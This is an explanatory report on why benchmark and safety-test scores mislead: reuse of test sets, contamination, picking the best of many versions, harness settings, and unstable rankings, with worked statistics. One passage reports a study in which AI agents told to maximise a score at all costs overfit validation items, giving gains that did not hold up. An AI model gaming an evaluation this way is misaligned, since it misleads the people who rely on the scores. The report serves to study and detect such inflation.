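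Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks, using up to 32,768 submissions. At the 90th percentile, the gap between the best score on the reused items and the score on held-out items averaged 4.1 points when the attacker saw only new record totals. It averaged 8.4 points when the attacker saw task-by-task scores for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. They leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

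### Why ordinary developers overfit so little

Most developers aren't trying to reconstruct the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who react only to clear improvements are in effect already following the Ladder's rule. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo-rating contest through the Ladder, the rankings hardly changed, so Kaggle's exact scores had apparently done little harm there.

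Competing models also resemble each other. If two models fail on the same items, chance affects their scores in the same way, so picking the higher scorer inflates the score little. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found, both in theory and in experiments, that image classifiers were similar enough to keep a test set useful for longer. Similar models can still improve on each other, since two that are 85% similar can differ in accuracy by as much as 15 points.

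Bertran and colleagues describe earlier work on another protection, which comes from having many possible answers. Someone who learns that a photo does not show a beagle still has hundreds of labels to choose from. A benchmark with only two labels, safe and unsafe, gets little of this protection.

Their own explanation is that successful strategies are short. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks and gave the agents a score after each attempt. Another agent then summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from the summary and the training data alone. The reproduction came within 5% of the original or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short can't hold much information about individual test items, so the gains were probably real.

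The protection disappeared when the team gave the agents the validation items and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. Fresh agents given a short summary could not reproduce any of those 38 results, or 6 of the other 64. Developers could check a suspicious improvement by having a fresh agent try to reproduce it in the same way. The results also suggest that Kaggle's record is partly due to hiding the answers, which a team working with its own benchmark can usually read.

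Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured this inflation most directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five tasks, in batches of 30 with different settings. From each batch, they picked one model by its score on a separate validation set and one by its score on the test set, then compared the two test scores. On the two image tasks, both methods picked the same model in more than 40% of batches. Choosing on the test set did raise the score, but usually by less than the variation between repeated runs.

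The results on the three language tasks were similar and less reassuring. On one, where models judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, the methods agreed in only about 13% of batches, and the inflation slightly exceeded the variation between runs for four of the eight model types.

Fregonara and colleagues found that rankings barely change if everyone tunes on the test set, and they conclude that the practice is relatively benign as long as researchers report it. That is reasonable for deciding which model is best, but a safety case usually depends on the failure rate itself. Tuning on the test set can make every model's failure rate look too low even if the ranking is correct.

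### The best of 20 checkpoints

Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints (copies of a model from different stages of training), tests each on the same safety benchmark and releases the one with the fewest failures. Suppose also that every checkpoint has a true failure rate of 5% on items like those in the benchmark, and that the checkpoints fail independently of one another.

On 200 items, each checkpoint fails 10 times on average. Let X be one checkpoint's number of failures. The best of the 20 has at least m failures only if all 20 do, which has probability P(X ≥ m)^20. Adding this up over m gives the average for the best:

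P(X ≥ 1)^20 + P(X ≥ 2)^20 + … + P(X ≥ 200)^20 ≈ 4.7

The winner therefore shows a failure rate of about 2.4%, less than half the true rate, even though nobody cheated and all the checkpoints are equally safe. If the developer requires a rate of 2% or lower, a single checkpoint has a 2.6% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 41%.

The effect is smaller on larger benchmarks. The winner's score is about 4.1% on 2,000 items and about 4.6% on 10,000. This fits the results from Kaggle, where contests with large test sets had small gaps.

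These figures assume that the checkpoints' mistakes are independent. If their failure counts had a correlation of 0.75, the inflation would be about half as large. Correlation doesn't remove ordinary noise, though. When the same 200 items are easy for all 20 checkpoints, they all look safer than they are, and comparing them won't reveal it.

The figures also cover only one round of choosing, and further rounds on the same items would usually add to the inflation. (How companies choose between versions of language models is a matter for the next section.)

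### When the reassurance applies to a safety benchmark

Kaggle's record is a good guide for a safety benchmark that resembles Kaggle's contests. Most of those contests had thousands of test items. Entrants saw their total scores but not the answers, and the private items came from the same source as the public ones. A benchmark of 200 items is more like the three tiny contests in the table of exceptions.

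Safety failures are often rare, however, so the expected number of failures is a better guide to the relative error than the number of items. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a benchmark of 10,000 items yields only 10 failures on average. The best of 20 independent checkpoints would show about 4.6, so its measured rate would again be less than half the true one.

How much inflation a developer can accept depends on the margin between the measured rate and the claimed limit. The pharmacy chain counted 20 dangerous answers to 2,000 questions and wants to claim a rate below 2%. If its assistant was the best of 20 independent versions, all with a true rate of 2%, the chance that the best would give 20 or fewer dangerous answers is less than 1%. The result is therefore still good evidence for the claim, at least for questions of the same kind. With 2 dangerous answers to 200 questions, the measured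 rate would also be 1%, but the best of 20 such versions would give 2 or fewer dangerous answers more than 99% of the time. That result would be almost no evidence for the claim until the chain had tested the chosen version on new questions.

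## Checking for leaked questions and hand-picked versions

Testing on new questions helps the pharmacy chain only if the assistant has never seen them and is the same version customers will use. A classic Kaggle contest largely meets both conditions, because the host supplies the training data and judges each team on entries the team chose in advance.

Language-model developers work under looser rules. They train models on a large part of the web, where benchmark questions and answers often end up, so the training data can include test questions, a problem called contamination. Developers can also try many versions or test setups in private and publish only the best score.

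### Questions the model has already seen

SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents, uses real bug reports and feature requests, called issues, from the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent writes a fix, and a program tests it. The issues and the fixes that human programmers wrote are old and public.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a popular subset of the benchmark. Some tests depend on details that the issue leaves out, so a model that saw the problem in training has information that other models lack. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. The results page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), from the model-testing company Vals AI, shows that the top score had reached 97% by September 2026, but it is impossible to tell from that score how much of it reflects skill.

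A contaminated model does better on old questions than on new ones of equal difficulty, but it is hard to make sure the difficulty is equal. Suppose the pharmacy chain's 2,000 dosing questions have been on the web for a year, and the chain pays pharmacists to write 1,000 new ones with the same mix of drugs and patients. The assistant gives dangerous answers to 1% of the old questions and 2.5% of the new ones. That difference is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the new questions may be harder.

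The chain can check whether the new questions are harder by giving both sets to an older model whose training ended before the first set appeared. If that model fails on 4% of each, the new questions are probably no harder, and contamination is a likely explanation for the gap. Adaptive overfitting is another likely explanation if the supplier used the old questions to choose between versions. In either case, the chain should base its forecast on the 2.5% failure rate from the new questions.

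### The Konwinski Prize

Another check uses questions that didn't exist when training ended. The Konwinski Prize, a Kaggle contest for coding agents, did this by collecting GitHub issues after entrants had submitted their agents. *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* describes the contest as a version of SWE-bench designed to be free of contamination. Latif (2025) reports in *AI Coding Contest's First Winner Scores Just 7.5%* that the first winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, solved 7.5% of the problems and received $50,000.

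Top scores at the time were about 75% on SWE-bench Verified and 34% on the full SWE-bench, which is harder. It's tempting to treat the difference between 75% and 7.5% as the size of the contamination, but much else differed:

- The agents ran offline with limited computing power, which favoured small, open models.
- The big AI companies did not enter their largest models. Andy Konwinski, who created the prize, said that scores would have been different if they had.
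- The new issues may have been harder. Reviewers had screened the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and the much lower scores on the full benchmark suggest that the choice of problems matters a great deal.

Running the winning agent on SWE-bench Verified under the contest's limits would give a fairer comparison. If it solved 10% there, contamination would explain very little of the gap. Contamination would be a serious possibility if it solved 50%, but researchers would still need to check whether the new issues were harder.

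Waiting for new issues also takes time, and the issues are no longer new once the contest ends. One alternative is to commission problems that have never had a public solution. DeepSWE, a set of 113 such tasks described by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), also makes it harder for an agent to look up an answer during the test. Looking up answers is a separate kind of leak, because an agent with web access can find them even if they weren't in its training data.

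### Keeping the test sealed

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which use puzzles that should be unfamiliar to the system being tested. It divides them into public, semi-private and private sets. Anyone can study the public set. Commercial models run on their companies' servers, so testing them on the semi-private set could leak its questions. The private set is for contest entries that run offline. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, calls this set "theoretically free from leakage". The foundation accepts record scores only on the semi-private and private sets.

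The evidence has a gap because the best-protected questions are used to score Kaggle entries, not the commercial models that most people use. Those models are tested on questions that their makers' servers have processed.

Scores on sealed questions are not always low, though. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the 2025 Kaggle winner scored 24% on the private set at $0.20 per task. The best verified commercial model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task (ARC Prize, 2025). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25% on the private set. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Each set has 120 puzzles, so chance differences in which puzzles each contains could explain a gap that small.

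Public scores can still be a poor guide. On ARC-AGI-3, in which models play unfamiliar games without instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize (2026) reports that an entrant who won a prize at the halfway point of the 2026 Kaggle contest also found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. Contamination could explain these results, but so could easier public games or entrants' tuning.

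### Picking the best of many private versions

Sealing the questions doesn't stop a developer from testing 30 versions and publishing one score. The best-documented dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and from the strength of its opponents. On the Arena's scale, ignoring ties,

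chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A 10-point lead means winning about 51% of votes, and a 100-point lead about 64%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about 2 million of these contests. They found that some companies could test unreleased variants on the site and publish only the result they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including the Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

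The team also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena, which runs the site, objects that the difference is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals (roughly 20 points either way) overlap. That is correct, but with intervals that wide, a developer who could publish the better score of two identical copies would gain about 6 points on average.

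Singh and colleagues simulated how much a developer could gain by testing more variants, and report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10, which doesn't fit that result. LMArena replies that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that this choice determines the result. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note criticising the simulation, also found negligible differences among 50 identical variants.

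A rough calculation supports LMArena's claim about the effect of luck. After 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 independent scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. To gain 50 points by picking the best of 20 variants, a developer would need scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points. Most of that spread would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the variants.

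Such differences are plausible, since developers usually test variants that differ. In the team's second experiment, two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find the version people prefer. That's a reasonable answer for someone choosing a chatbot by its popularity with Arena voters, but it is less help in forecasting a different outcome, because the variant that wins votes may be no better at anything else.

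The same problem arises when developers train on prompts from the site. Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts. Raising the Arena share of the training data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena notes that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't measure a gain on the Arena itself. It is still good evidence that training on questions like those on a test can raise scores, even if no exact question leaks. Private testing also gives developers more of those questions. When the team went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

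### Rerunning the version people get

To correct for lucky selection, evaluators can keep the chosen version unchanged and test it again on data that wasn't used to choose it. LMArena says its constant supply of new votes does this automatically, and that the bias shrinks to zero as votes arrive. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

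This remedy works less well if the old votes stay in the calculation. Suppose a model has 3,000 votes from before release, which overstate its score by 11 points, and then collects 2,000 unbiased ones. The combined score is still about 6.6 points too high. Using only the new votes would remove the bias immediately but make the score noisier.

New votes don't help if they are for a different version of the model than the one released. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena, which puzzled users because it seemed worse than some models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives a possible explanation: Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one available to users. A buyer can check for this by running the released version on the same kind of test and comparing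 the scores.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every variant's score and limit each developer to a stated number of private variants, perhaps three at a time. LMArena answers that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit variants if there is capacity. Open access makes the contest fairer, but readers still need to know how many versions a developer tested to get a score.

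### One model, two setups

Even with one version and one sealed test, a developer can still choose between setups. A model needs surrounding software, often called a harness, that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers between steps. ARC-AGI-3 shows unusually clearly how much the choice of harness matters, because the ARC Prize Foundation tests models in two harnesses and publishes both results.

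Its standard harness gives all models the same simple interface and lets them carry forward written notes. The alternative, a provider adapter, uses features the model's developer built for managing long tasks. For OpenAI's models, the adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

| Model | Highest score ARC Prize lists | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
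| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The standard scores come from Faisal, who also confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon used provider adapters for their higher scores. The top model depends on the harness, with GPT-6.2 Astra leading in the first column and Claude Fable 5.2 in the second.

Settings within a harness also affect scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for an earlier model at six levels of reasoning effort, which is how much the model thinks before it acts. In the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, all scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the best came from "high" effort. The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% therefore changes both the effort level and the harness. At maximum effort in both harnesses,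 the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so nearly all the gap remains.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the gain came from retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game with these settings, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

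Some setups also select which scores to keep. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write a program to represent each game's rules and test it against what happened in the game. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, reran any game with a score below 80 using Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score. Part of their 99% may therefore come from the reruns. A user would get that benefit only if the product could tell when its first attempt had failed. The rest of the score could well be real, since GPT-6 Astra later did about as well on the semi-private games with its own adapter.

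The 2026 Kaggle contest gives further evidence that harnesses matter. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score. Halfway through the contest, the team led with a small open model that played by writing and running code. The games and conditions differed, so the higher score doesn't mean the winning entry's model is as capable as Astra.

ARC Prize uses one harness to compare models on equal terms and another to measure how well each performs with its maker's own tools. Someone forecasting safety needs to know instead how the model will behave in the product's setup. If the test measures a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, a bare harness could make the model appear far less capable than it will be for a user with better software. If the test measures how often the model gives harmful answers, a bare harness could raise or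 lower the measured rate.

### What to ask the developer

Four kinds of information make it possible to check a published score for these problems.

1. Versions tried. How many versions did the developer score on this test, and what did each one get? The best-of-20 calculation in the previous section shows how much the number matters on a small benchmark. Settings and repeated runs count too if the developer kept the best result.
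2. Setup. Which tools, memory, filters and reasoning effort did the model have, and how many attempts? The answer should also name the exact version tested and list any differences from the product on sale.
3. Dates. When did the questions first appear, when did the training data end, and when did the test take place? The date for training data should cover any later training, because a model can learn leaked questions then as well.
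4. Who held the test. Who wrote the questions, who could read the answers, and did the questions pass through the developer's servers? If they did, the developer should say whether it stores them or trains on them.

The pharmacy chain might learn that its supplier tried 14 versions on a public benchmark, with web search turned off, and has no record of whether the questions were in the training data. The supplier's score would then be weak evidence. The chain could have its own pharmacists write new questions, keep them from the supplier until the test, and run them once on the released assistant with the website's settings, without having to reconstruct what happened on the benchmark.

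## Deciding whether a ranking would survive a second test

A sealed test of the released version gives a fairer score, but buyers often use scores to choose between systems. If the pharmacy chain is comparing two suppliers' assistants and one scores slightly higher, the chain needs to know whether that assistant would also score higher on another set of questions.

Kaggle entrants use "shake-up" to mean the change in ranks between the public and private leaderboards. It can be large even when scores barely move, because a small change in score can move a team past many close rivals. If 200 teams are spread evenly between 94% and 95%, neighbouring teams are 0.005 percentage points apart. A team that loses 0.1 points, which is 10 items out of 10,000, drops 20 places.

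A large shake-up in the rankings is weak evidence of overfitting. *KohakuRAG* (2026), a paper on a system that searches documents to answer questions, analyses a contest in which the top 20 public teams changed places substantially when the private scores appeared, but the leading public teams generally remained competitive.

### Two systems half a point apart

Suppose one system truly gets 95.0% of items right and another gets 94.5%, and an evaluator tests both on 1,000 fresh items. If their mistakes are independent, the difference between the two measured scores has a standard error of

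√[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.055 × 0.945) / 1,000] ≈ 0.01, or 1 percentage point

The true difference between the two systems is only half a standard error. A normally distributed result falls more than half a standard error below its average about 31% of the time, so the worse system would rank higher in nearly one test in three.

Real systems tend to fail on the same items, which makes the order more reliable. An item that both get right or both get wrong has no effect on the difference. Let b be the share of items that only the better system gets wrong, and c the share that only the worse one gets wrong. Then, for n items,

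standard error = √[(b + c − (c − b)²) / n]

If both systems fail on the same 4% of items, b is 1% and c is 1.5%. The standard error falls to 0.5 points, and the chance of the wrong order falls to 16%.

| Test items | Wrong order, independent mistakes | Wrong order, mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 6% | under 0.1% |

Half a point may sound trivial, but if every mistake is a dangerous answer, the second system gives 10% more of them.

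Blum and Hardt tried out the Ladder on real submissions from a photo-rating contest. Among the ten best public submissions, they compared the leader with each of the others on the 8,400 private items, using a paired test, which looks at differences item by item. After correcting for the nine comparisons, they found that only the submissions in 8th and 9th place differed significantly from the leader. The other seven may also have differed in quality from the leader, but 8,400 items were too few to show it by this fairly strict standard.

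### The winner's lead and the noise

In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) looked for the same problem in eight Kaggle contests, five on diagnosis and three on segmentation (outlining a structure in a scan). They measured evaluation noise by how much the difference between public and private scores varied across entries. They compared this noise with the winner gap, the winner's lead over the entry at the top-10% mark.

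In five contests, the gap between the winner and a top-10% entry (the winner gap) was smaller than the variation one would expect from changing the test set (the noise). In a sixth contest, on finding collapsed lungs, scores fell from the public to the private test set by more than the winner gap. Varoquaux and Cheplygina call this overfitting, but also say such a shift can come from biased data. They describe all six contests as showing diminishing returns. Only the contests on Covid-19 abnormalities and on outlining nerves had a winner gap larger than the noise.

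The comparison is rough. The measured noise includes luck on both the public and private test sets, but the final ranking depends only on the private one, so the method may put too many contests in the diminishing-returns group. The winner probably also had some good luck, which inflates the winner gap and has the opposite effect. The count of six could be off by one or two, but it is still a good reason to doubt that a medical-imaging winner is better than the entry at the top-10% mark.

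### How organisers keep score

A ranking can also change when the entries and the data stay the same. In *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018), Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues recalculated the results of 56 segmentation tasks from 2015.

One common metric, the Hausdorff distance, is the largest distance between the algorithm's outline and the expert's. A variant ignores the most extreme 5% of distances. In one task, the algorithm that ranked last of ten on the original metric ranked first on the variant. The right metric depends on the use, since a single stray point might matter a great deal to a surgeon but very little to someone estimating the volume of an organ. A safety team makes a similar choice when it decides whether to judge an assistant by its worst answer in a conversation or by its typical one.

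Organisers also have to combine results from many scans. They can combine each algorithm's scores and then rank the algorithms, or rank the algorithms on every scan and then combine the ranks, using either the mean or the median. In some tasks, changing the method changed almost every team's rank. Rankings were more stable when organisers took the mean of each algorithm's scores before ranking.

Maier-Hein and colleagues also compared rankings across 13 pairs of experts who had outlined the same scans. Switching from one expert's outlines to the other's changed the ranking for 15% of the pairs with the most common metric, which measures overlap, and for 62% with the trimmed distance.

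Finally, the team redrew the test cases at random 1,000 times for each task. The winner's first place was stable in only 21% of tasks with the overlap metric, and in 11% and 9% with the two distance metrics. This is probably because the tests were small. The median task in the team's wider survey of 150 contests had 20 test cases. In one task, 67% of the losing teams could have come first if a single test case had been left out, depending on which one.

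Many contests also ignored missing results, which gave entrants a way to cheat. A quarter of the 419 losing algorithms would have come first if their teams had withheld their poor results. A safety benchmark that leaves out crashed or unfinished runs has the same weakness.

### The CODS 2025 agent contest

A contest at the CODS 2025 data science conference used hidden tests to evaluate AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment. In a typical task, an agent might have to identify which faults in a cooling machine the available sensors could detect. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered, about 25 scored above zero, and 11 completed both tracks.

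Teams in the planning track improved how the agent divided a job into steps, and teams in the execution track improved how it carried those steps out. Every team used the same model, Llama 3 70B. Teams got public scores on 11 scenarios during the contest, and the organisers then ran each team's highest-scoring entry on 11 hidden scenarios.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
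| Mean public score | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Mean hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation, public to hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The public leader in execution fell from 8 scenarios passed on the public test to 5 on the hidden one, while two other teams rose from 5 to 7. Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores had no value for predicting hidden performance, but the data are too limited to support that conclusion.

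An agent with a true success rate of 55% gets a score with a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 11), or 15 points, on 11 pass-or-fail scenarios. Suppose the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points and were exactly the same on both sets of scenarios. The expected correlation between public and hidden scores would be only

10² / (10² + 15²) ≈ 0.31

With 13 teams, a correlation of −0.13 or lower would still occur roughly one time in twelve. The example exaggerates the noise somewhat, because all the teams faced the same scenarios, and a hard scenario can lower everyone's score without changing the order. But the 95% confidence interval around −0.13 runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the result is compatible with a public score that is moderately useful or useless.

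The planning result is firmer. Its interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, so public planning scores did predict hidden ones to some extent. (The paper's appendix gives 0.62 instead of 0.69. The p-value printed beside it fits a calculation on 11 teams, so it probably covers only those that completed both tracks.)

The mean planning score fell by 11.3 points, or about one and a quarter of the 11 scenarios. One or two harder scenarios could explain that. Part of the drop may also come from selection, since the organisers chose each team's entry by its public score.

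Noise is probably a better explanation than distribution shift for the reshuffling in execution, because the shift looks modest overall. The paper describes the hidden scenarios as coming from "unseen asset classes", meaning new kinds of equipment, but the ones it lists concern the same site and mostly the same machines. Some are close rewordings of public ones. For example, one public scenario was to summarize a machine's events in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart was to summarize those from the first week of that month. The questions about forecasting software changed more.

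The final ranking also had a scaling problem. For each track, the organisers added 60% of the public score, 30% of the hidden score and 10% of a semantic-matching score. The public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100, but the semantic-matching score ran from 0 to 1, so it could add at most 0.1 points. The organisers then weighted the planning track at 40% and the execution track at 60%.

The team Smart Maintenance Crew beat WaterLevel by 0.227 points on a test where a single scenario is worth about 9 points. WaterLevel would have won if the organisers had either put the matching score on the same scale as the other scores or weighted the two tracks equally. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of track weights and scales for the matching score, and the official winner came first in 44% of them. The combinations range from counting only planning to counting only execution, and few organisers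 would choose either extreme, so 44% is not the probability that the team was best.

The heavy weight on public scores also affected the ranking. On the hidden scenarios, the winner passed 5 of 11 in each track, while BlueCube, which finished fourth, passed 6 in planning and 7 in execution. Hidden scores alone would have put BlueCube ahead of the winner, but a lead of three scenarios out of 22 is too small to show that it had the better agent.

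### Resampling the ranks

Anyone with the item-by-item results can check how fragile a ranking is:

1. Make a table with one row for each test item and one column for each system.
2. Draw rows at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new table is as long as the old one. Statisticians call this bootstrapping. Drawing whole rows keeps every system on the same items, so shared mistakes stay shared.
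3. Rank the systems on the new table. Repeat this a few thousand times and count how often each system takes each place.
4. Report systems as tied if their order often reverses or if the difference is too small to matter.
5. Repeat the ranking with other reasonable metrics and weights, chosen before seeing which system they favour.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applied a version of this method to a set of coding problems. The leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came first in 57% of the resamples, and only 3 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models had a clearly established order. Running the models again on the same problems would average out variation in their answers, but the ranking would still depend on which problems happened to be in the test.

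When systems are equally good and one happens to score a point higher, ordinary bootstrapping centres its resamples on that lead as if it were real. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) instead draws fewer items in each resample than the test contains, which makes the noise large enough to outweigh accidental leads. It then scales its estimate of how much luck raised the winning score to the full test size.

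They applied the method to a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 models and 500 tasks, in which two models tied for first at 79.2%. The two leaders had a 30.5% and a 29.0% chance of coming first, and the third-placed model had a 26.4% chance. Thirteen models belonged in the top group, though some of them may be distinguishable on the full 500 tasks, because smaller resamples make the order of two slightly different models look less certain than it is. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck had raised the leading score by 0.9 points. The top score on the benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

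Some rankings are less fragile. In *Classifier uncertainty*, Tötsch and Hoffmann (2021) studied a Kaggle contest on classifying cell images, with about 15,000 private images. They estimated a 93% chance that the winner was truly the best, but the order was quite uncertain from fourth place down. They simulated each entry's accuracy separately, which ignores mistakes the entries had in common and probably makes the ranking look less certain than it was.

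A small test can produce a stable ranking if the systems' scores are far apart. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared five AI content moderators on seven benchmarks with 200 items each. When the researchers repeatedly drew 50 random items from each benchmark, the moderators ranked in the same order as on the full benchmarks in 92% of draws, using the main accuracy measure.

### What to resample

The rows should be whatever the evaluator wants to generalise over. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) show that this choice can change how certain a ranking looks. They compared 15 models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, using 57 subjects and 100 prompt wordings. The models had clearly distinct ranks when they treated every combination of question and wording as a separate observation. When they instead treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all possible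 subjects, the ranks overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth.

Both calculations are valid, but only the second helps much in predicting how the models would rank on a new subject. If the pharmacy chain has 2,000 questions about 100 drugs and expects customers to ask about other drugs, it should resample by drug, keeping each drug's questions together. Resampling single questions would make the ranking look too certain if each assistant is good on some drugs and bad on others.

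Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest an indifference margin, such as 2 percentage points, below which two models count as practically equal. The margin keeps a very large test from confidently ranking models by differences nobody would notice. In a safety test, the margin has to reflect the harm. If the limit on dangerous doses is 2%, a margin of 2 points would be far too wide.

Resampling cannot introduce a kind of item that the test lacks. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, examined the document-ranking leaderboard of MS MARCO, a benchmark for search engines. They resampled its 5,793 public queries 1,000 times, and the leader came first in 91.2% of the trials. On 45 private queries that had never counted towards the leaderboard, the leader's average place was third or fourth, depending on the metric. When the same queries were scored with more detailed relevance labels from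 a separate evaluation, it was fifth or sixth. Some of the drop may be noise, because 45 queries is a small sample. But the further drop with different labels suggests that the order also depended on how the benchmark defined a good result. Bigger changes in the data can disrupt a ranking more, as they did in a contest on detecting deepfakes.

### Safer and safe enough

Suppose the pharmacy chain gives both suppliers' assistants the same 2,000 new questions. The first gives 20 dangerous answers and the second gives 28. Both get 12 of the questions wrong, which leaves 8 that only the first got wrong and 16 that only the second did. If the assistants were equally safe, a split at least this favourable to the first would happen about 8% of the time. The first is probably safer, but the chain can't be very confident.

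The chain can be more confident that both are acceptable, because the upper 95% confidence limits on their failure rates are about 1.5% and 1.9%, below the 2% it can tolerate. If the counts had been 60 and 100, the order would almost certainly have been the same in a second test, but the chain should have rejected both.

Choosing the safer of two systems requires knowing only which one ranks higher. A mistake is most likely when the two are nearly equally safe, and it then does the least harm per answer. Showing that a system is safe enough requires knowing its actual failure rate, and estimates of that rate can be unreliable even when the ranking is fairly stable.

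In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' responses to 400 harmful requests under 12 differently worded sets of instructions. The wording alone changed the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. The models' rankings were much more stable, with an average Kendall's tau (a rank correlation based on how many pairs are in the same order) of 0.89. This means that, on average, fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order.

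An automated judge could therefore correctly identify the safer assistant and still be useless for checking the 2% limit. Before using the judge for that, the chain would need pharmacists to mark a sample of the same answers, to see whether they rate about as many dangerous as the judge does.

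## Measuring what happens to competition winners on unfamiliar data

A few competitions have measured how scores and rankings change on data from a new source, either by drawing the hidden test from that source or by running the best entries on another hospital's data afterwards. Some leading entries lost less than 1 percentage point, one lost 27, and a breast cancer detector did better in the second country where it was tested than in the first.

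### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

A deepfake is a video in which a neural network has swapped one person's face for another's. In December 2019, Facebook and several partners opened a Kaggle contest to build software that detects them, with $1 million in prizes. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports 2,114 participants and 35,109 submitted models.

The organisers filmed paid actors and made the training fakes themselves. The details are in Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*. The biggest difference between the public and hidden tests was that half the hidden clips came from the internet:

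| | Training | Public test | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 119,154 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of fakes | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| Source | Actors | Actors not in the training set | Half new actors, half internet |
| Added blur, noise, overlays and so on | None | About 79% of clips | About 79% of clips, with new kinds such as a dog-face filter |

The best model on the public test classified 82.56% of clips correctly. Selim Seferbekov's model won on the hidden test with 65.18%. The 17-point difference is between two different models, so it doesn't measure how far the winner fell. Seferbekov's model ranked fourth on the public test, but Meta AI doesn't give its accuracy there. The public leader finished outside the top five on the hidden test. No entrant reached 70% on the hidden clips, so the public leader's accuracy must have fallen by more than 12 points.

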